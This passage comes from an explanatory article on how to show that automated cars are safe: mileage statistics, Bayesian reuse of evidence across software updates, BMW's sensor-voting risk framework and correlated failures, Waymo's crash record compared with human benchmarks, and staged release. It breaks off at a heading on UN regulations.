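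Driving demanding routes would produce more failures per mile, but testers would have to correct for the unrepresentative sample, as importance sampling does in simulation. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had done this on the road. They think it is more promising to estimate the rates of component errors, which are more frequent, provided engineers can justify how they combine the rates.

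They conclude that every approach is incomplete or has other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace field testing. Even scenario tests need road data to show which scenarios occur. This finding doesn't rule out methods that shorten road tests without replacing them entirely.

### When the software changes

A fleet of 1,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in about 15 months, but developers rarely leave their software unchanged for that long. Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

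Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a death, and its developers then replace the pedestrian detector. The new detector might miss people in a situation that the old one handled well, and the earlier miles can't show whether it does. Strictly, the developers would have to start counting again from zero. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can significantly change its behaviour. But discarding all 200 million miles seems excessive if an update only corrects a spelling mistake on the passenger's screen.

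Developers can replay recorded sensor data through the new software. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this can remove the need for a new road test after each software change, if the replay is valid and the hardware stays the same. Moving a camera or changing its resolution alters the data, so the old recordings may no longer represent what the car's sensors would record. Replay is also limited for software that controls the whole drive, because the recording does not show, for example, how the driver behind would have reacted if the new version had braked earlier.

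Others try to extrapolate from the trend across versions, as Butler and Finelli did. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted models of this trend to 51 months of public data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars. Zhao and colleagues later cautioned that these models can occasionally make seriously wrong predictions, even for a system they usually describe well. A falling takeover rate suggests progress, but the next update can still make the car worse.

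### Reusing earlier evidence conservatively

The same 2019 paper applies conservative Bayesian inference to road testing. The assessor states only the beliefs they can support, rather than a complete prior, and then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable conclusion.

In a simple version, the assessor has a prior confidence of θ that the car meets a strict engineering goal of at most ε deaths per mile. The claim to be tested is that the rate is at most λ, which is higher than ε. The least favourable prior places the car exactly at ε if it meets the goal and just above λ if it does not. After *d* miles without a death, confidence in the claim is at least:

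θe^(−ε*d*) / (θe^(−ε*d*) + (1 − θ)e^(−λ*d*))

Let λ be the human death rate from Kalra and Paddock and ε a tenth of it. An assessor who is 90% confident in the goal beforehand needs about 76 million miles without a death to become 95% confident in the claim. One who is 50% confident needs about 300 million, more than the original 275 million. (The two calculations do not measure quite the same thing, because this 95% is a degree of belief about the particular car.)

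Prior knowledge can therefore save a great deal of driving only if it is already strong, and it has to come from the car's design and from verification. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining such assurance. Anyone who asserts 90% confidence without that evidence is using an opinion in place of about 200 million miles of driving.

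Earlier versions of the software can supply some of this prior confidence. Suppose an old version drove 16 million miles without a reported crash, which supports 95% confidence that its crash rate was at most a tenth of the human rate of 190 per 100 million miles. Suppose the assessor is also 90% confident that an update has not made the car worse. The chance that either judgment is wrong is at most 5% plus 10%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the new version's crash rate is also at most a tenth of the human rate.

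By the formula above, the new version then needs about 700,000 crash-free miles to support 95% confidence that it crashes no more often than people do, compared with about 1.6 million without the earlier evidence. But if the assessor is only 60% confident that the update did no harm, the earlier evidence no longer reduces the mileage needed. How much the old miles count therefore depends on the evidence about the update, such as regression tests and an analysis of which functions it affects.

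This calculation is simplified, but published methods use similar reasoning. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes work that reuses evidence from before a change by assuming an improvement, or by including some prior confidence that the software has no faults. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer limits early deployment and expands it as safe operation supports stronger predictions about the next period.

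Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether to let an automated car continue or to intervene. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes twice without need and twice fails to intervene when it should. A less detailed log might record only that there were four failures. They find that conclusions from such data can be dangerously optimistic even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

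Even with better records, if the monitor stops the car and there is no crash, someone has to work out whether the car would have crashed if it had not stopped. That usually requires a simulation, which has its own errors.

### Releasing a system without statistical proof

Junietz and colleagues accept that nobody can prove before release that automated cars meet any of the usual risk limits. They argue that requiring such proof would block progress and might cost lives, if automated cars become safer through use. In the aircraft data they cite, each new generation of airliners at first had a higher fatal accident rate than earlier generations, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years.

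The comparison with airliners supports careful monitoring after release more than it supports early release. Airliners had trained crews who could intervene, and aviation authorities investigated accidents thoroughly. The first people exposed to a new car, including those outside it, also bear a risk for the benefit of later ones. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence accumulates, which would at least limit how many people face the initial uncertainty.

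### What modest mileage can support

Road tests of ordinary length can measure failures that happen often. If ten cars each drove 300 hours without a drift, they would show with 95% confidence that a lane-keeping assistant meets BMW's example limit of one gentle drift per 1,000 hours. A longer test could show this even with some drifts. Ten drifts in 20,000 hours would give an estimated rate of one per 2,000 hours, with a 95% range from about one per 4,200 to one per 1,100.

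A modest number of test miles can also show that a system is unsafe. Human drivers have 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, and a car that crashed at that rate would have five or more crashes in a million miles only about 4% of the time. A developer whose car has five therefore has good reason to suspect that it is worse than a human driver, without waiting for data on deaths.

By 2015, Google's early test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes, most of them too minor to require a report to the authorities. A study that Kalra and Paddock cite found that the cars might have fewer property-damage-only crashes than human drivers, but the results did not support a conclusion about injuries or deaths.

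Those cars also had trained drivers ready to take over, so a crash-free record is evidence about the car and the driver together. A developer that wants to remove the driver has to examine each takeover and estimate what the car would have done alone. Recording takeovers helps developers find and count frequent faults, but the number of takeovers does not give a crash rate, because some takeovers prevent a collision and others are only precautions.

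## Can data on components reduce the driving needed?

A car can be more reliable than any of its sensors if the others compensate when one fails. Engineers can therefore use a fairly short test to measure how often each sensor fails, then calculate how often the whole car would fail. BMW took this approach with its motorway traffic-jam system, sold as Personal Pilot L3, which let the driver look away from the road. The framework that Werling and colleagues describe can greatly reduce the driving needed, but only if engineers know how often the sensors fail together.

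### Three sensors and a vote

In the paper's introductory example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. An error by one sensor therefore cannot prevent the car from braking for a pedestrian or make it brake when there is not one.

In a test of 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Dividing misses by encounters would give the first sensor a failure probability of zero, but a sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters could still fail in a later one. Werling and colleagues instead start from a flat prior, which gives an estimate of (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2). The three probabilities are then 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, or about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003.

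The vote fails if two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is:

*p₁p₂* + *p₁p₃* + *p₂p₃* − 2*p₁p₂p₃* ≈ 0.000011

The first three terms each cover one pair of sensors. Each term also includes the case in which all three sensors miss, so the last term subtracts the two extra counts.

The car would therefore fail about once in 91,000 encounters. Engineers who treated the car as a black box would need about 91,000 successful stops in a row to reach the same estimate, which Werling and colleagues round to 100,000. Testing the sensors separately reduces the number of encounters by a factor of about 100. (These are average estimates. To show with 95% confidence that the car fails no more often than this, engineers would need about 270,000 successful stops.)

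### From a hazard to a risk estimate

BMW's full framework has more steps, only some of which verify or validate anything.

| Step | What engineers do | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard scenarios | List situations in which the car could hurt someone and give each a share of the tolerable risk | Sets requirements |
| Redundant design | Choose sensors, software and backups that could meet those requirements | Sets requirements for the parts |
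| Building and testing | Check that the hardware and software follow the design | Verification |
| Component measurements | Measure how often and how badly each part falls short | Supplies data for validation |
| Stochastic simulation | Combine the measurements to estimate injuries per hour | Validation |
| Sensitivity analysis | Find out which factors contribute most to the risk | Guides changes to the design |
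| Field monitoring | Watch for differences between real use and the model | Continues the validation |

Werling and colleagues follow one scenario through most of these steps. In a traffic jam, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly across the lane. If the automated car continues straight, it will hit the stopped vehicle.

They assume that this happens once in 50 hours of driving and that one in ten such collisions is fatal. If the system never reacted, someone would die every 500 hours. They allow one death per billion hours from this scenario, so the car may fail to react only once in 2 million encounters. Supporting that figure by testing the whole car would take about 2 million successful encounters, or 100 million hours of ordinary driving.

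The design again uses three sensors and a vote. Each sensor has its own software, which requests emergency braking if an object comes too close. Engineers train the networks in this software on separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. They then verify the voting software, for instance with tests that exercise every line and branch of its code. Those tests show whether the software brakes when two sensors request it, but not how often two sensors will miss the same vehicle.

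Engineers must first find out which conditions matter. Then, to measure the sensors, they recreate the scenario 1,000 times on a test track, with positions and speeds drawn from customers' driving data. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, the angle of the stopped vehicle affects detection only at high speed. Changing one factor at a time over 100 tests missed this effect because the angle changed only at low speed, while 96 tests covering all 16 combinations of four factors found it.

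The three sensors again miss 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues misprint the resulting estimates at a tenth of their correct values, which would make the vote appear to meet its limit of one failure in 2 million. With the correct values, the vote fails about 22 times as often as the limit allows, even if the misses are independent. To support the limit, engineers would need about 2,450 encounters in which no sensor misses, which is still far fewer than 2 million.

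The simulation also includes late detections, since a car that brakes late may still hit the vehicle. From 100,000 simulated encounters, Werling and colleagues estimate 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour. This rate, from a single scenario, is about seven times the illustrative human benchmark of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Most of the risk must come from late detections, because the estimated probability of injury per encounter is about five times the probability that two sensors miss the vehicle.

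The sensitivity analysis points to the car's speed as the main factor. The engineers reject a lower speed limit for the whole system because customers could then use it too rarely. They also reject faster sensor reactions, which would cause more false braking. Vehicles stop across the car's lane because the next lane is congested, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. A car built exactly to the first design could have passed verification, but only the risk estimate showed that the design had to change.

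### When the sensors fail together

The sensors use different physical principles, so it is sometimes reasonable to assume that they fail independently. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of direct sunlight, which can blind a camera while a radar keeps working. But a calibration error can shift the measured positions of objects while every sensor still appears to work normally. Software can also delay or freeze the data before the car combines it.

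Some objects are difficult for more than one type of sensor. Werling and colleagues say that radar and lidar software can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) describes an earlier analysis that identified reflective and transparent objects as hazards for both cameras and lidars.

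Suppose a shared cause makes all three sensors miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. The car's failure probability rises about tenfold, from 0.000011 to about 0.00011. The test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal this, because there is a 90% chance that the shared cause would never occur during it.

Engineers would need about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss to show, with 95% confidence, that shared causes arise less than once in 10,000 encounters. They would need about 270,000, as many as for a test of the whole car, to show that shared causes add no more than the original 0.000011. The hundredfold reduction in driving therefore depends on other evidence that the sensors rarely fail together.

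Engineers can deal with a shared cause much more easily once they know about it. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are partly hidden behind an obstacle. Each sensor misses 10% of these pedestrians and 0.1% of the others, independently within each group. On average, a sensor misses about 2 pedestrians in 1,000. Engineers who used only that average would calculate that the two-out-of-three vote fails about 12 times in a million. The correct figure is about 283 in a million, because the sensors tend to miss the same pedestrians.

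To find the correct figure, engineers can test the two groups separately and weight the results by how common each group is. A few hundred tests with partly hidden pedestrians would be enough to measure a miss rate near 10%. BMW's framework applies this idea with a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities influence which others and assigns probabilities to them. In one example, rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. Treating these effects as independent would underestimate the risk.

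### Measuring dependence

Engineers often express dependence as a correlation, which is 0 if two sensors' misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same objects. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, derive its effect on a system that fails only when two subsystems fail together. If each fails with a small probability *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, then:

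probability that both fail ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

The following figures apply this formula to two sensors that each miss one object in 1,000.

| Correlation | Probability that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between two sensors' misses makes joint misses 11 times as common as they would be if the misses were independent. When one sensor misses an object, the other misses it 1.1% of the time instead of 0.1%.

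Such a small difference is hard to measure. Suppose engineers want to show that two sensors miss together at most twice as often as they would if their misses were independent. The second sensor must then miss no more than 0.2% of the encounters that the first one misses. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers need about 1,500 encounters that the first sensor misses, and the second must catch all of them. If the first sensor misses one in 1,000 encounters, that takes 1.5 million encounters, as many as testing both sensors together for a failure rate of 2 in a million. Gottschalk and colleagues also conclude, from a different calculation, that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

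They also estimate how many labelled images developers would need to show that a perception system causes fewer deaths than human drivers do. In their most favourable case, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion images. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. At their lowest labelling cost, about €0.78 per image, labelling would cost roughly €40 million if the subsystems were independent and €29 billion if they had that correlation.

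Gottschalk and colleagues then trained pairs of neural networks to recognize handwritten letters and small photographs. Networks trained on the same images had error correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. With separate training images, the correlations fell to between 0.57 and 0.66, but the networks also made more mistakes. Changing the networks' structure or starting values made little difference. In another experiment, the researchers gave networks images of three-dimensional digits from different directions, to simulate different sensors. This reduced the correlations more effectively, but not enough to reduce the driving needed as much as independent errors would.

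These experiments show that separate training data, which BMW uses to support its independence assumption, may leave a strong correlation. But they did not measure how often a real camera and radar fail together. The networks that recognized letters and photographs got between 9% and 34% of the images wrong, and Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings do not directly apply to physically different sensors.

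*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares real camera and lidar detectors object by object to study which kinds of object make them disagree. This comparison cannot reveal a pedestrian that both detectors miss, so engineers also need an independent record of who was there.

Engineers get more information from each test if they record how far away each sensor first detects an object, instead of only whether it does. Successful runs then help show whether the sensors' detection distances tend to shorten together. BMW's framework can include this dependence in its simulation. Complete misses are harder to model because they may have different causes from late detections. Werling and colleagues mention several standard models of dependent failures but acknowledge that engineers would have to estimate how dependent the failures are from rare events.

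### What the BMW paper establishes

The paper shows how to calculate a risk, but outsiders cannot use it to check the risk of BMW's product. Werling and colleagues are describing their own framework, and they say they sacrificed some realism in their examples, particularly in the numbers. They report that the system was performing as expected on the road, but give no crash or injury rates.

The injury estimate also leaves out software bugs. Werling and colleagues say there is no widely accepted statistical measure of software reliability, so the framework relies on ISO 26262 development practices to make bugs sufficiently rare. Concluding that a system is safe from even a very low simulated injury rate therefore means assuming that those practices worked.

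To repeat the analysis, an outside assessor would need each sensor's output, the rules for combining the outputs, and enough knowledge of the software to look for shared causes of failure. Testing the complete car requires none of this and includes shared failures automatically, but it takes much longer.

BMW no longer offers the system. In March 2026, the company confirmed that demand had been too low for the option to be profitable (BMWBLOG, *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech*, 2026). Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reported in November that BMW was still developing the technology. Validation may have contributed to the cost, since *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege* (auto motor und sport) lists extensive validation and monitoring among the system's technical demands. None of this suggests that the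 system was unsafe, but it sold slowly and was on the market for about two years, so BMW has less driving data with which to check its predictions.

### Systems trained end to end

BMW's calculation requires parts that engineers can test separately. In a system trained end to end, a single neural network may turn camera images directly into driving decisions. The network need not output whether a pedestrian is ahead, so engineers may be unable to count how often it fails to detect one. Adding more sensors does not solve this problem if one network combines all their data. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that engineers can only test such a network directly.

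*Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes Tesla's approach as end-to-end and camera-based. Tesla runs new software in the background of customers' cars, looks for errors with more than 200 automatic triggers, and uses the recordings for retraining. This process can improve the software, but it does not by itself show that the software is safe enough to drive. Ullrich and colleagues say Tesla had published no further information about its safety argument.

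A developer could keep the end-to-end network and add separate safety checks. BMW's design is divided in a similar way. One channel combines data from all the sensors to drive comfortably, while simpler channels check for danger using one sensor each. If at least two of those checks find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path. Developers can then focus the safety argument on the simpler channels and have less need to predict everything the comfort channel might do.

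Using a checker to supervise a driving network is probably easier in a traffic jam than in a city. At low speed on a motorway, braking in the lane is usually a reasonable response to danger. In a city, the right response may be to brake, steer or keep moving to clear a junction. A checker that can choose between these needs many of the capabilities that made the original network hard to assess.

### The VVM project

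VVM, a German research project coordinated by Bosch and BMW, addressed the harder case of city driving. Galbas, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper*, set out its central claim, that an ADS developed with the project's method operates within its ODD at an acceptable risk. They support this with four narrower claims:

- A set of scenarios represents the ODD completely enough.
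- Designing for safety from the start keeps the system's complexity manageable.
- A common risk-management process identifies hazards and reduces their risks.
- A safety argument connects the evidence from all stages of development.

Like BMW's framework, VVM allows engineers to test parts as well as the whole system, and moves as much testing as possible into simulation. The main difference is that Werling and colleagues show how to turn component measurements into an injury rate, while Galbas and colleagues describe a wider argument that could use such a rate as evidence. A low injury rate for the listed scenarios would support the central claim only if the list is complete enough.

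Galbas and colleagues give three reasons to believe that their model of the operational design domain (ODD) is sufficiently complete. They say they have a method for describing the elements of the ODD, a formal proof that the method can produce such a model, and a validation step that checks whether any new scenarios appear. That check is essential because the proof depends on assumptions about the real world.

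Suppose engineers drive for 10,000 hours without finding a new scenario. At 95% confidence, this shows only that new scenarios appear less often than about once every 3,300 hours. If one in 1,000 of them caused a severe or fatal injury, the injury rate from new scenarios could be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the illustrative human benchmark. Galbas and colleagues write that their approach makes it possible to "convincingly prove" the safety of an automated driving system. That claim is too strong unless developers can show that undiscovered scenarios are much rarer or much less dangerous than in this example.

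## What does a deployed fleet show that tests could not?

Once a fleet is in service, its cars encounter each situation at its real-world frequency, and the operator can count how many people get hurt. These counts provide a check on the risk estimate that supported the release, but they cannot justify the first release because they are available only after it.

A fleet's crash record can show that its developer's estimate was wrong even if the fleet crashes less often than human drivers. Suppose a developer predicts 0.4 injury crashes per million miles, but the fleet has 10 in its first 10 million miles instead of the expected 4. If the prediction were correct, the chance of 10 or more would be less than 1%. Part of the safety case is therefore probably wrong, even if human drivers have such crashes three times as often as the fleet.

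Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also describes using a safety case before release and fleet data afterwards. According to its *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated page of company figures, the safety case supports the claim that a new version is safe enough, and the fleet data check that process. Ullrich and colleagues write that Waymo's acceptance criteria are predictions until deployment. But the figures on that page compare the fleet with human drivers, not with those predictions.

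### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas. The company compares their crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The ranges below follow from the crash counts and account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

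| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

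The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected. It reports 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes. It also reports 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected, but that difference could easily be chance.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists, published by its own researchers in 2025, covers only 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes. Waymo says it uses the same methods for the newer figures.

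### An outside count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. Their preprint, *Rise of the machines*, covers Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024.

Comparing crash rates was difficult mainly because operators of automated cars had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often report nothing. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's fame. Of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents, 64 might qualify. That is 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower (95% range 60% to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

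This judgement is subjective, but only a large error would reverse the result. Waymo's rate would match the human one only if 203 of the 372 incidents had been worth reporting. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 16% of the incidents they had judged too minor to report. Adding 16% of Waymo's excluded incidents would still leave its rate 44% below the human one.

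The results for particular types of crash are less certain. Waymo's cars ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did (range 63% to 98%). Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often (range 65% less often to 3% more often). Only three crashes involved cyclists, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 62% lower than human drivers' to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's longer record allows a much more certain estimate for cyclists.

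The automated car may not have caused most of these crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was or may have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reached a similar conclusion about 38 serious crashes. But both relied on the operator's descriptions. Also, a car that brakes without good reason can contribute to a crash even when someone else runs into it.

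The mileage also comes from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this dependence by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes overall, they should make up a smaller share of the total. In the paper, the two approaches agree on the direction of the differences. Comparing the mix covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

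### Which human drivers?

The choice of human benchmark can change the result more than chance does. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and busy districts have more crashes. It also adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas, and do not adjust for unreported crashes.

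The allowance for unreported crashes matters less than the choice of area. Without the allowance, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. A harsher check applies the other researchers' average for all their cities, about 1.5 per million miles, to Waymo's 271.3 million miles. That gives about 405 expected crashes, so Waymo's 183 would be 55% fewer. This check is unfair to Waymo because it counts minor injuries that human drivers might never have reported, and it mixes different years. Waymo still does better than human drivers, but the size of its advantage is much less certain than the ranges in the table suggest.

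In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. The company estimated that it had avoided 841 crashes and assumed that each would have injured at least one person. But 841 isn't a minimum, because the estimate depends on the benchmark, and the harsher benchmark gives about 220.

Other differences between the two groups of drivers are harder to correct:

- **Time of day.** Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo has only annual averages for human mileage and cannot adjust for this. In the insurance institute's data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If its cars do more of their driving at night, the comparison understates their advantage.
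- **Type of road.** Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in those data happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. If this reflects where the cars drive, part of the advantage comes from slower roads. Analysts whom Quartz (2026) cites also note that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.
- **Age of the car.** Newer cars have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that allowed for this. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo took part in that study.
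- **Empty cars.** About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. This cannot explain the whole advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and those crashes fell by a similar amount.

The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Comparing a robotaxi with that average shows how it changes the present level of harm, but not whether it drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues make this point, and write that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

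### Deaths are still too rare

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. At the human rate in those areas, the expected number was 1.1. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance.

The longer record also does not settle whether the fleet has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which implies three or four in 271.3 million miles. The insurance institute's figures imply about six, partly because they count every driver involved. Even with six expected, the fleet would need a total of zero or one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A fleet with half the human rate would have only a 20% chance of a total that low.

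Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths, and it groups them with serious-injury crashes. The 95% reduction for that wider group is based on only three crashes. Waymo also lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, so the count may rise. Two more crashes would lower the reduction to 91%.

The company also points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence about how the software handles situations where people made mistakes, but an automated car could cause deaths in ways that do not appear in records of human driving.

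CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that the trends can't be trusted without much more driving. That is reasonable for deaths but too strict for injuries in general, because Waymo has had 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had several hundred.

### What the average conceals

Waymo's totals combine every version of its software. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons, and that researchers commonly pool versions. But pooling can hide a bad update. Suppose the latest version had driven 10 million miles and doubled the rate of injury crashes. It would have had about 13 injury crashes instead of 7, but the rate for the whole record would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles.

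A crash rate also omits dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped buses about 20 times that school year. At least one of these violations happened after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. Waymo recalled the software in December.

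These violations would not have affected the crash figures, which include only collisions. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, 20 passes would cause an average of 0.02 injuries, too few to detect among the fleet's other injury crashes. To measure this hazard, an assessor has to divide the number of illegal passes by the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. For example, 20 violations in 2,000 encounters would be a failure rate of 1%.

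The law says when drivers must stop for a school bus, so engineers could test for this before release. Driving on public roads still exposed situations in which the cars failed to comply, and outsiders with cameras helped find them. Teoh and colleagues also mention a federal investigation into a separate crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

Some hazards arise only when there are many automated cars. The insurance institute's data include two minor collisions between Cruise cars in 2023. A developer that tests one car at a time would never see such a collision.

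### Silent testing

Developers can collect evidence from real roads before they let new software drive. In silent testing, also called shadow mode, the software receives live sensor data and decides what it would do, but a human or an earlier version controls the car. Engineers then examine the cases where the software's decisions differ from how the car was driven.

Running new software silently works well for finding errors that do not depend on how others react. In the earlier emergency braking example, 60 million km without false braking would support the claim with 95% confidence. If 10,000 customers each drive 15,000 km a year with the new software running silently, they cover that distance in about five months. Whenever the software would have braked hard, engineers check whether there was anything to brake for.

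Silent testing, like replaying recorded drives, is much less informative about driving decisions. If the human accelerates at 2 m/s² for three seconds and the software would have held its speed, the car ends up 9 m ahead of where the software would have put it. From then on, the sensors record a situation that the software would not have been in, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened. They also can't tell from a disagreement alone whether the software was wrong, since the human may have made the mistake.

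The silent software adds no risk as long as it cannot affect the controls. The risk begins when it takes over, and even a long silent test leaves the effects of its own driving largely untested.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer lets the system drive but limits where it operates and who rides in it. Waymo's announcements describe the usual order. A specialist first sits in the car while it drives itself. The company then removes the specialist and carries only employees. It later admits members of the public from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app. In Houston, Waymo carried more than 100,000 people from the waiting list between February and August 2026 before opening the service to everyone.

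This order protects passengers more than people outside the cars. Pedestrians encounter driverless cars as soon as employees start riding alone, and the later stages only add more such cars. The earlier, supervised stage also carries risk. In 2018, one of Uber's development vehicles killed a pedestrian even though a human was supervising it.

The mileage at each stage limits the claims it can support. The table gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without an event to show that its rate is lower than the human rate, calculated by applying the Poisson formula to the human rates already given.

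| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Fatal crash | 0.022 | 136 million |

A small pilot could therefore show fairly quickly that a system injures people less often than human drivers do, but showing the same for deaths would take more driving than a small pilot could provide. The results would also apply mainly to the places where the pilot ran. When Waymo moves from city streets to freeways, as it is preparing to do in Dallas, little of its earlier evidence will support claims about safety at higher speeds.

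### Is it fair to learn on public roads?

Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but nearby pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to take part in a trial. They bear some of the risk while the company gains the data and the revenue. Lower average harm does not fully answer this objection, because the people the cars injure may not be the people they save.

Human drivers also put others at risk without asking them, and delaying safer cars harms people too. Waymo cites another RAND study, which modelled the release of automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers. In the model, releasing them early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

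That argument assumes that the cars are already at least slightly safer than human drivers. Suppose a fleet would drive 100 million miles a year, over which human drivers would have about 21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Each year of delay would mean about four more such crashes if the cars are 20% safer, or about four fewer if they are 20% more dangerous. The case for early release therefore depends on the evidence available beforehand, and Waymo's later record is not evidence that another company's first cars are safe.

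The objection is weaker when a developer has learned what it can from simulation, supervised driving and silent testing, starts with few cars, and stops if the results are worse than predicted. Liu and colleagues add that an outside body should test the cars before large-scale deployment, since companies reveal little about their procedures. After release, outsiders need both crash reports and mileage to tell whether the risk was worth taking. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage data and no national rule required companies to publish it.

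## How do regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices divide the two tasks?

Regulators decide which evidence a developer must produce and who checks it. The UN's new rules for automated cars rely mainly on the manufacturer's written safety argument. Aviation authorities put more weight on checking the requirements before anyone builds the product, and medical regulators can ask for a trial with patients.

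### Two UN texts and their legal status

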